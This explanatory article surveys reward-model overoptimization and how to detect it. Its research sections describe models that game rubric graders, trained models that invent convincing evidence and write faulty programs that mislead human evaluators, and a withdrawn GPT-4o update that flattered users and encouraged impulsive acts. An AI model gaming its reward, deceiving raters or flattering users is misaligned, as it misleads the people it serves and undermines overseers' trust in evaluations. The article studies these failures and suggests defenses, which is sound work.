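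The gold score here is the gain over a randomly chosen answer. The expression under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has changed the mix of answers that users see. It is 0 when *n* is 1 and grows slowly with *n*. The constant *α* sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the imitation's errors reduce the gain. The gold score peaks when *d* = *α*/(2*β*).

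With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, choosing from 16 answers gives a *d* of 1.35 and a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and drops to 0.66 with 60,000, so most of the benefit comes from the first 16. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results when they extended the tests to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve had a similar shape, with the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*.

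Larger imitations and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the imitations predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and the health service has only 900 votes. Developers often add a penalty that keeps an assistant close to its original behavior, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

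These were GPT-3 models, and the gold scorer was also a model. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model's scores diverge from those of the scorer it imitates, but it doesn't test whether human votes track quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall.

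### Training on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study at Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether a rubric's specific criteria are harder to exploit than an overall judgment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on thousands of medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM grader decided which criteria each answer met.

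The researchers compared two graders. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The panel, used only for testing, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria that all three panel members rejected, among those for which the model being trained had just started to earn credit.

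| Grader used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. The medical model trained with GPT-4o mini also declined on HealthBench, losing a quarter of its improvement between its peak at step 200 and step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

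About a third of the wrong credits came from criteria with two parts. For example, a criterion might require an answer to warn against taking ibuprofen with lithium and to list the symptoms of too much lithium, but the grader would give full credit for the warning alone. Graders also gave credit when an answer only implied a claim or was on roughly the right topic. The service could avoid some of these mistakes by splitting each two-part criterion in two.

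Using a stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with that grader, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included, which encourages longer answers with more claims, though their evidence is a correlation. All the judges were language models, so the result doesn't prove that patients would prefer the original, but it is a strong reason to check factual correctness separately when an assistant has been trained on such a rubric.

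### Learning to convince the raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the scorer has the same weaknesses as the human raters. They used two tasks with known correct answers and sampled 250 questions for each. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

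For reading, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot. The table compares people's judgments before and after this training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
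|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The researchers calculated the last column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison covered the same questions. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

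Two findings support this explanation. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Someone with three minutes has to rely heavily on the argument. A clinician with a drug reference and enough time should do better, but a website visitor voting on a medical answer may do no better than these raters. Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the problem, since LLM graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' later experiment approved more and more unearned claims during training.

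### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, the problem reached ChatGPT's very large user base. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. For example, a patient who wanted to stop taking blood pressure tablets might have received encouragement instead of a warning.

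The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

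OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when test results and user metrics look good.

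This is OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. But its account of the tests shows that a trial with real users can't catch a fault that those users enjoy.

### The Llama 4 variant on Chatbot Arena

Earlier that month, Meta had entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Chatbot Arena. It differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

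Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so people could read the answers, and said it would add the downloadable version to the site. It also said it was updating its policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. Even if the votes for the custom version were sincere, someone choosing a model to download couldn't rely on them, because they were for a different model.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

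A company can also tune to a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, which is best-of-*n* selection applied to whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's rules made this possible for a few large companies. They collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

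LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't dispute that private testing took place. It argues that a policy published in March 2024 already covered such tests, and that any developer may enter as many variants as the site has room for. It also reports that LMArena helped Cohere test nine models before release. The two sides disagree more about how much private testing raises a score.

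Singh and colleagues' simulation isn't good evidence of how much testing several variants raises a model's score. One passage in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but another reports only about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

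In a real experiment, the researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is indeed ordinary chance. But a company benefits from chance if it can publish the higher score. With intervals of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

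New votes reduce this advantage. If half of a model's votes were cast after the company chose it, and the earlier votes still count, about half of the 21 points will remain. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after release. This addresses luck, but not variants that voters really do prefer. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best model. It is good for a buyer who wants what voters want, but the winning variant may also be the one that flatters voters most.

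The dispute about data is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, but that figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose developers don't release everything used to make them. Singh and colleagues had counted those separately, at 29.7%, so their total for both kinds is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

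Access was still unequal between companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. On some days, one of their models appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons, while Reka, a smaller company, never had a model in more than 3.3%. LMArena explains this inequality by saying that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

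Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard. The result is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to this kind of question, but weaker evidence that human voters would notice the difference.

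Arena has since become a business that earns its money from a paid evaluation service for AI developers, including companies it ranks, and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. This is a good reason for outside audits of which variants Arena tests and which scores it publishes, although it doesn't show that payment affects anyone's rank.

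### Warning signs

The clearest sign of overoptimization is a score that rises while a separate measure of quality falls. Suppose the company that makes A tunes it to the service's preference predictor and produces three new versions. Clinicians check 300 answers from each version, on questions the company has never seen (all the numbers are invented).

| Version of A | Predicted win rate against version 1 | Answers without a false claim | Average length |
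|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 140 words |
| 2 | 58% | 90% | 165 words |
| 3 | 64% | 89% | 210 words |
| 4 | 69% | 82% | 280 words |

The predictor scores version 4 highest, but that version's truthfulness is 8 points lower than version 2's, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. The service should keep version 2 or 3. If clinicians had checked only 50 answers from each version, a drop of this size could easily have been due to chance.

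Growing response length is an easier sign to monitor, although it isn't proof. Flattery needs its own test. The service could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion, such as "I'm sure ibuprofen is fine with lithium." If a new version agrees with the mistake more often than the old one did, tuning has probably made it more sycophantic.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that training has stopped improving the answers, and it needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. While this gap shrank, the model was still learning what the rubric asked for. When GPT-4o mini was the grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The correlation with the panel's score was 0.91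 or higher in all four training runs. The method is promising, but it needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and four runs are too few to rely on it alone.

### Defenses and the evidence for them

Collecting fresh human votes is the standard remedy, although *CARE* (2026) notes that it is slow and costly. New votes correct scores that were high by luck, as with the identical copies, and reveal errors that a predictor makes but people don't. They don't help when the new raters have the same weaknesses as the old ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had taken no part in training the models, and the models still misled them. The service still needs clinicians to judge truthfulness and safety.

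Testing an assistant on questions kept out of training can reveal that its developer tuned it to familiar questions. The ArenaHard experiment supports this, because the gains on Arena-style questions mostly didn't extend to other tasks. But new questions aren't enough if the scorer stays the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested their models on questions held out from training, GPT-4o mini's scores still rose much faster than the panel's.

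The service therefore needs a separate scorer that plays no part in tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is the best evidence for this, since it showed when the training score had stopped tracking quality. The separate scorer should be as different as possible from the one used in training. Combining several reward models only partly solves the problem, as with panels of LLM judges, because the models share errors, as *CARE* and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) both note. A developer who keeps choosing the version that the separate scorer rates highest is tuning to that scorer too, so the service should use it sparingly and replace its questions from time to time.

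A newer approach combines preference and rubric rewards. It is meant to make models both please people and meet explicit requirements, so that exploiting a weakness in one reward is less likely to earn a high score. In October 2026, Arena described training image models on 5 million of its pairwise votes together with rubric-based rewards. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard.

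The ranking is good evidence that Arena's visitors like the images, but much weaker evidence against overoptimization, because the training votes and the leaderboard votes both come from them. To show that the rubrics helped, someone would have to compare the model with a copy trained on votes alone and have independent raters judge both.

*Strong Reward Only*, a study of image models, found that using several rewards doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, and that success depends on how reliable each reward is. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), also working on image models, warn that hand-written rubrics may not reflect human preferences, and propose learning rubrics from data instead. OpenAI was already combining several rewards when it updated GPT-4o, and a new reward still helped upset the balance between them.

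Developers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty criteria before training starts. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step so that a model can't tune itself to a fixed list. Neither method can reward a quality the rubric never mentions. If the service's rubric has no criterion for false claims, an assistant can keep adding them even as the other criteria change.
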